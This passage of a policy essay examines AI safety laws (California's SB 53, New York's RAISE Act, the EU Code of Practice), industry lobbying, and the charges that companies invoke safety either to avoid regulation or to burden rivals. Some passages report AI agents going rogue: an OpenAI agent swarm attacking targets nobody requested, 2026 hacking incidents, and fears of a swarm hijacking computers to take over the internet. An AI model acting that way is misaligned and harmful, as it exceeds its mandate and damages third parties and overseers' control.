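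Some of the narrowing happened in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

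The committee's list is unusually direct evidence of industry influence because it gives the reason for the changes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weaker bill to lobbying by technology companies. But the list doesn't show which group asked for each change. Several trade associations still opposed the bill or wanted further amendments, though the committee noted that some may not have had time to update their positions.

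SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had requested in its letter of July 2024: freedom over the content of its framework, no new regulator, 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and no whistleblower protection for contractors. The law did not include the liability rule that Anthropic had offered in exchange, although Amodei had considered transparency insufficient without stronger incentives. It does threaten a $1 million fine, but that is a far weaker incentive than liability for a catastrophe.

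Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway. It wrote to the committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The final law resembles what Anthropic had requested earlier, but this does not prove that Anthropic caused the changes, since trade associations had also objected to the reporting deadline and the special whistleblower rules.

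### How the other companies' positions moved

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear on either side of the committee's list. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, joined two other business groups in a letter asking for changes. It is hard to tell from such a letter how strongly any one member objected.

OpenAI's changes of position are the easiest to follow. It supported federal licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 it asked California to count companies' participation in federal or European arrangements as compliance with state requirements. SB 53 grants a narrower version of this request. The state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and a company that chooses the federal rule but breaks it also breaks California law. OpenAI and Meta welcomed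 the final Act, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen it.

This record fits a company that resists a burdensome rule, accepts a lighter one and then asks for more regulation when its own models cause a scandal, but it also fits a company that learned from experience. We can't tell from OpenAI's public letters which explanation is right, because either kind of company would have written them.

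### New York's RAISE Act

New York repeated the pattern more quickly. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally used SB 1047's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the bill required developers to have reasonable safeguards and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, preferred this approach to SB 53 because the state could act against a company that failed to protect the public.

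New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amended version, which dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and largely follows California's law. It also set a new $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

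Although the amendments weakened parts of New York's law, they kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. No California agency has such power under SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists disclosure of company ownership among the other additions. The department could use its powers to make New York's law stricter without another vote in the legislature.

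When Hochul signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for federal legislation. By then they knew that she had negotiated the changes, so their support is weak evidence of how they would have treated the version the legislature passed. Google and Meta were less visible in the public debate over the bill.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act doesn't specify how, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its central requirement is a safety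 framework much like the ones the developers of these models had already published.

Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply. Those that refuse must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, far more than SB 53's $1 million.

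Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, though Google warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the code goes beyond what companies were already doing, but Meta rejected all three chapters and may have objected more to the copyright provisions than to the safety ones.

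The code goes beyond earlier practice by requiring developers to send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. The Seoul commitments of 2024 gave no authority that role.

### Enforcement by late 2026

These laws had produced little visible enforcement by December 2026. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and no such case appears to be public. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until August 2026, which left little time for a case.

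An absence of cases could mean that companies are obeying the law or that officials aren't looking for violations. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many have been filed until the state's Office of Emergency Services produces its first anonymised summary, due from January 2027.

The hacking incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in California's SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener calls this a mistake. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report incidents that cause catastrophic harm, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. They usually don't have to report a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage.

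SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. A model acting on its own, without a user's request, would have counted if the episode demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that a particular break-in increased that risk, but the state could have argued that the company had to report it within 72 hours. The EU code is clearer. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

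### A draft for the law or a limit on it

On the more favourable interpretation, companies tested the content of these laws before legislators adopted it. In SB 53's findings, which support this interpretation, the legislature observed that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. By September 2025, the trade associations were arguing about fines, deadlines and trade secrets. They did not claim that a developer couldn't write a framework, which would have been hard to argue when several companies already had.

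The law also applies to companies that had done less. Lawfare names xAI as a developer that SB 53 forces to be more open, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says much of the Act turns existing claims into common duties. The Act still requires more than some companies did voluntarily. For models above its threshold, developers must publish a safety report by the time of deployment, and Google did not do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could argue that the Act exempts an "experimental" release like that one because it is mainly for evaluation, but a court could decide whether that was true.

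The less favourable interpretation is that existing practice limited what legislators could demand. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles catastrophic risk, but sets no minimum level of safety. It also fines a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When it dropped the policy's promise to pause training two months later, it did not necessarily change anything California could enforce.

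But company practice does not explain why the stronger bills failed. SB 1047 drew on the same frameworks as SB 53, and legislators in both California and New York voted for duties that went well beyond them. The governors then insisted on weaker duties. Contrary to what the displacement model would predict, the frameworks did not satisfy the legislatures. They seem instead to have provided a compromise after a governor had rejected something stricter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later bills' shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

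Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two interpretations:

- **Duties beyond existing practice.** SB 53 has a few. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. These duties give officials new information but do not oblige a company to make a model safer.
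- **Changes in conduct.** A useful study would compare companies' security, testing and reporting before and after January 2026 with those of developers outside the law. There are so few leading developers that one company's decision could determine the result. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says that California still needs a stronger system for checking companies' claims, without which researchers would be measuring mostly what companies choose to publish.
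- **Provisions removed at a company's request.** The committee's list shows that opponents obtained major concessions on SB 53. Drafts and correspondence from both governors' offices could show which companies asked for each change and whether they cited their voluntary frameworks as the reason.

Later legislation suggests that SB 53 did not make existing practice a lasting limit on regulation. Illinois went further by requiring audits, a provision that California had dropped. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the state's legislators now want independent auditors stationed inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes a much stricter California bill of 7 December, SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. The hacking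 incidents may explain these two proposals better than SB 53 does. Both would require things that companies don't already do, so the companies' letters about them will be more revealing than their praise for SB 53.

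## The opposite charge, and who uses each

By late 2026 some of the companies that had tried to weaken or stop SB 1047 were asking for stricter laws. Critics who think companies invoke safety to avoid regulation have trouble explaining this. Critics who make the entrenchment charge can explain it easily, since they think leading AI companies stress the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller and open-model rivals can't afford to follow.

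The idea is older than AI. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added an example in 1983. Baptists support laws that close liquor shops on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell liquor illegally on Sundays, and they benefit from the Baptists' sincerity.

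Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the example to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. The bootleggers in his version are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

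The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. It argues that "stated concerns around safety" would be Anthropic's means of doing the same, and it lists restrictions on open-source models first among Amodei's aims. Critics quoted by Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, also expect American companies that favour open models to lose out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge.

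Some people on the left use the same vocabulary to argue for regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, a New Republic article headed "Regulatory Capture", calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" take charge of AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Gomez competes with those companies, but his complaint about self-regulation would be a reason for more government involvement, whereas Sacks used his version of the charge against state laws.

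### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

The charge became much louder in September 2026, after Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

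His plan had three steps, each with a role for government. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic would do this at once, and governments should require the others to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help where laws, such as antitrust law, might prevent this. Third, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

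Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic could have written the same sentence, because a company that is ahead would like a slowdown that keeps it ahead. But a company worried only about safety would also want coordination, because slowing down alone would let a less careful developer take the lead.

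OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. It calls for US-led international standards. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that CAISI and national industry bodies would help set them, building on the safety institutes of about ten other countries. The standards could cover how to measure the share of AI research that is automated, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

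OpenAI had supported licences in 2023, but its proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. OpenAI also wrote that the standards should favour no particular company or business model, and that developers of open models should have a say. These terms make it seem unlikely that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. The proposal looks much more like what Yew and Judge describe, a technical programme that could make binding rules seem less urgent.

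Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models. The government can block a release, and even internal training or use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
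3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The essay also opposes two things that companies often want in return for accepting regulation. According to the passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

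Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the power to block training as "something close to a license to train". Altman and Brockman published their own essay hours after Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that their essay named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### Who would bear the cost

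Rules favour large companies when the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose safety reports, audits and the staff to manage them cost any company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 2 per cent for one that earns $1 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A law without a size threshold would favour the largest companies, as Andreessen fears. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smallest company pays nothing, and the $1 billion company, which may be the more serious challenger, spends the largest share of its revenue on compliance.

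SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Great American AI Act draft all have a threshold at that level. This answers much of Sacks's complaint on behalf of start-ups, at least for the laws Anthropic had supported when he made it. He could reply that legislators may lower a threshold later, or that each state may write its own law. Those are arguments for watching the thresholds and for a single national rule, but they don't show that SB 53 was a barrier to small companies.

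The charge is stronger for open models, where a revenue threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a law requires developers to stop people from misusing a model after release, a company with a closed model can watch for abuse and close accounts. A company that has published its weights can't do this, even if it is as rich as Meta. A test before release seems fairer, but if testers first remove the safeguards from open models, as a criminal would, a very capable open model may fail while an equally capable closed one passes.

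This unequal burden isn't by itself evidence of a bad motive. If an open model's safeguards are easy to remove, the model is easier to misuse than an equally capable closed one, and a rule aimed at misuse should burden it more. The dispute over motive then depends on whether open models help attackers more than defenders, which nobody has settled.

A speed limit could also keep companies in their current order. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and improves by 20 points a year, while a challenger's scores 80 and improves by 30. Without a limit, the challenger catches up in two years. If the law limits both to 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind for as long as the law lasts. If the limit applies only to models that have reached 100, the challenger reaches 100 in eight months and narrows the gap to about 7 points.

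Parekh reports that in September Amodei suggested two methods of pacing. One would cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, and the other would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By November he preferred the second. It entrenches leading companies less than a cap would, because it leaves challengers alone until their models become dangerous and lets a company with better safeguards overtake one with worse. But Amodei has not published a bill, and much would depend on who sets the thresholds. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack plans that its supporters don't hold, and supporters promise benefits that may never appear.

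### One critic, both charges

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) combines the two charges. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This would cost Anthropic little because it has already paid for these practices, while its competitors would have to start from nothing.

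Karpf also thinks the evaluators would be too weak. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and threatens enormous fines. He asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where advertised salaries for entry-level jobs are around $400,000. He argues that somebody with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

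Karpf isn't contradicting himself, because a rule can be too weak to constrain the company that wrote it and still be too expensive for a rival. Friendly evaluators might barely affect Anthropic, while a smaller company would still have to pay for a team of them. He is less convincing when he writes that Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and the November one warns against trusting self-regulation "as a complete solution". Karpf's objection to evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill does apply to what Anthropic has done so far, since its arrangement is voluntary. Amodei also writes that the White House Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. That somewhat overstates the accord, which asks for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't ask that they have an employee's access.

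### What each account predicts

The two charges generally predict opposite behaviour. A company that uses safety to avoid regulation should want fewer binding rules, while one that uses it to burden rivals should want more. A sincerely worried company may want either, but not in the same pattern as the other two.

| Conduct | Safety as a way to avoid rules | Safety as a way to burden rivals | Sincere concern |
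|---|---|---|---|
| Support for specific bills | Opposes binding bills and points to voluntary measures | Supports bills that cost rivals more, and resists exemptions for small or open developers | Supports bills that reduce the danger, even if rivals gain from them |
| Lobbying behind the scenes | Asks for weaker duties than it praises in public | Asks for wider coverage of rivals and special treatment for its own methods | Asks for roughly what it asks for in public |
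| Costly duties | Accepts only what it already does | Accepts costs that weigh more on others | Accepts some costs that rivals do not share |
| Enforcement | Resists it in general | Welcomes it against rivals and contests it against itself | Accepts well-founded action against itself |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the first column well, especially since the company cited voluntary commitments in arguing against the bill. Its later requests to strengthen SB 53 fit less well. Anthropic's efforts to narrow SB 1047 also fit the first column, though Amodei said they were meant to make the bill more effective. On thresholds, there is little sign of the conduct in the second column. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after legislators had raised its revenue threshold, and the mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in July 2026 would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

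Private lobbying is harder to observe, but one early example became public. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME obtained the document and published it in June 2023. By then Altman had told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. About a week after that testimony, he suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the suggestion. One can read this as OpenAI seeking light rules for the products it was selling and strict rules for future models, which the leading company could most easily get licensed. But GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license, so he could have sincerely held both views.

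A later episode is a better example of a company that fits both charges. Within about two months in 2026, OpenAI sought binding restrictions on its Chinese open-weight rivals and optional standards for itself. Between the two, it also signed the letter defending open weights, which suggests it was adjusting to events rather than following a plan.

Anthropic only partly fits this pattern. It wants export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would restrict Chinese developers, and in June it objected when the government restricted two of its own models. But it is also asking for a law that could stop its own training runs. Amodei's condition is that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", which one would expect from a company that had just been through the June order, whatever its motives.

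Both companies have accepted delays that their rivals did not have to accept. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and now waits 14 days before it lets a new model do research on future models. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. These delays are evidence of sincere concern, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies lost by them, and in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it commercial reasons to look careful.

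Amodei's position on liability is more informative than the delays. If following the law gives no protection in court, the companies with the most users and money have the most to lose. Neither charge explains why a leading company would ask for such a rule. A defender of the entrenchment charge could answer that lawsuits threaten small companies more, because one judgment could bankrupt them. This is true of some lawsuits, but the laws under discussion target catastrophes, and a small company is less likely to have built the model that causes one.

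Amodei risked little by asking for a law in September, when a bill had little chance of passing. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings that month as running into political intransigence in Washington. The November essay was riskier because the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and were preparing legislation, though Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto anything they pass. These positions will be easier to judge once a bill has text, because Anthropic's lobbyists will then have to say which clauses they want to remove, and somebody may obtain their letters.

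### The arguments that stop regulation

People who study the AI industry's influence should have noticed if safety were its main argument against binding rules. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for instance by deciding which problems officials talk about; 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 described influence over academics.

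These answers are closer to Yew and Judge's argument than to Sacks's. Agenda-setting could include drawing attention to distant dangers, and influence over academics fits the tobacco comparison. But the 17 interviews record only what experts believe, and those who worry about industry power may expect weak rules because they have usually seen weak rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, then found 249 instances of them in 100 articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of existing law, which included disputed interpretations of privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour law. The three arguments people used most often to justify this conduct were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national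 interest requires lighter regulation.

Safety is not among the three, which suggests that companies and officials who oppose regulation mostly do so openly, on economic and national grounds, and that the mechanisms Yew and Judge describe are a smaller part of the industry's influence. But the count measures how often an argument appears in the news, not how many votes it changes, and the paper does not estimate how much capture takes place. Reuters journalists are also less likely to report a frame that works by going unnoticed, such as a clause in a technical standard, than a speech about red tape.

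The national interest usually means the race with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win this race. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and a similar submission from Google.

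Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three. The first is that a country's lead from deregulation will last, but the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by weakening rules soon disappears. The second is that regulation substantially slows innovation, but clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. The third is that a faster, less regulated industry leaves the country safer overall, but deregulation removes the checks that make it harder for anyone, including an adversary, to use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

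The evidence on the second assumption is indirect, since much of the research Abiri relies on concerns environmental rules. His point about short leads could also count against him, because if the United States is only three months ahead, a compulsory three-month test uses up the whole lead. That matters little if both countries will end up with the same models anyway, but it could matter a great deal if the first country to reach a certain capability could use it to disable the other's defences. People who accept the China argument tend to believe that this could happen. Abiri answers that a country racing towards such a capability is likely to deploy a system it can't control.

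Amodei takes the race with China seriously, but he would regulate AI at home and slow China through export controls and tighter security. This approach would burden companies like Nvidia instead of weakening safety rules. Companies can therefore use the race to justify quite different policies, and each has tended to favor the one that burdens it least.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two political groups used this argument in the 2026 elections. One, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its founding backers in August 2025 included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. The group said it had raised $125 million that year. It wants a single national framework for AI to replace state laws, which it presents as a threat to jobs, innovation and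 America's lead over China.

On the other side, two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First Action to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The group campaigns for transparency and limits on chip exports, and against overriding state laws without strong federal protections.

The super PAC Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, although one of the super PAC's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. A committee linked to Public First Action then paid for advertisements supporting Bores, so people at two competing AI companies were helping to fund opposite sides of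 one primary. The attack over Palantir doesn't inform voters about AI rules, but other state legislators can see from it that they might be attacked if they sponsor such rules.

People who make the entrenchment charge can point to Anthropic's donation, since the company is paying to elect people who would regulate its industry. But the charge is incomplete, because the side that wants to remove state safety laws announced about six times as much money as Anthropic gave, and did not raise it by warning about dangerous AI. Brockman's funding of that side complicates any account of OpenAI's motives. He signed the White House Accord and co-wrote the November essay on keeping people in control, while helping to fund a campaign against a legislator who had made some of those precautions compulsory.

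### Distraction and the ethics–safety quarrel

Researchers who work on discrimination, surveillance and labour often call their field AI ethics, to distinguish it from AI safety in the narrow sense of preventing severe harm from advanced systems. Many of them suspect that talk of human extinction distracts from people whom AI is already hurting. For example, legislators who spend their time on a possible catastrophe may overlook a biased hiring program. This is a third suspicion about safety language, and it doesn't require companies to want any particular law.

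Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about its present effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

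Among the public, then, concern about one danger does not seem to reduce concern about another. Legislatures are different, because a committee has limited time and can send only a few bills to a vote. An experiment on headline readers can't show whether a hearing on biological weapons replaces one on hiring software. It also measures the effect of a brief exposure, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

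The quarrel was sharpest in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the risks of language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored exploited workers and the concentration of power. But they also wanted regulation to enforce transparency, as safety advocates in California did two years later.

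Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* argues that the two camps share an opponent. Its author, who identifies with the safety side, contrasts both camps' modest lobbying with that of the technology companies, and counts thirty lobbyists working on AI at Meta alone. He suspects that companies benefit from the quarrel, and cites Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, who urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks". Here a company plays down catastrophic danger to resist regulation, the reverse of what Sacks and Andreessen describe. The article also notes that both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

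Clegg's remark is weak evidence that Meta was trying to divide its critics, since Meta may have believed it, as many researchers do. But the case for a common interest doesn't depend on Meta's intent. An ethics advocate who wants to know whether a model discriminates and a safety advocate who wants to know whether it can help build a weapon both need a law that lets outsiders test the model and protects employees who report problems. Carson's group, which concentrates on advanced AI, and the Tech Oversight Project, which stressed child safety and civil rights, both opposed the Great American AI Act draft.

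Their interests can still diverge when Congress offers a compromise. Under that draft, safety advocates would have gained mandatory audits, but illustrators and writers would have lost California's law on disclosing training data. A federal minimum would avoid this trade-off by letting states keep stricter laws.
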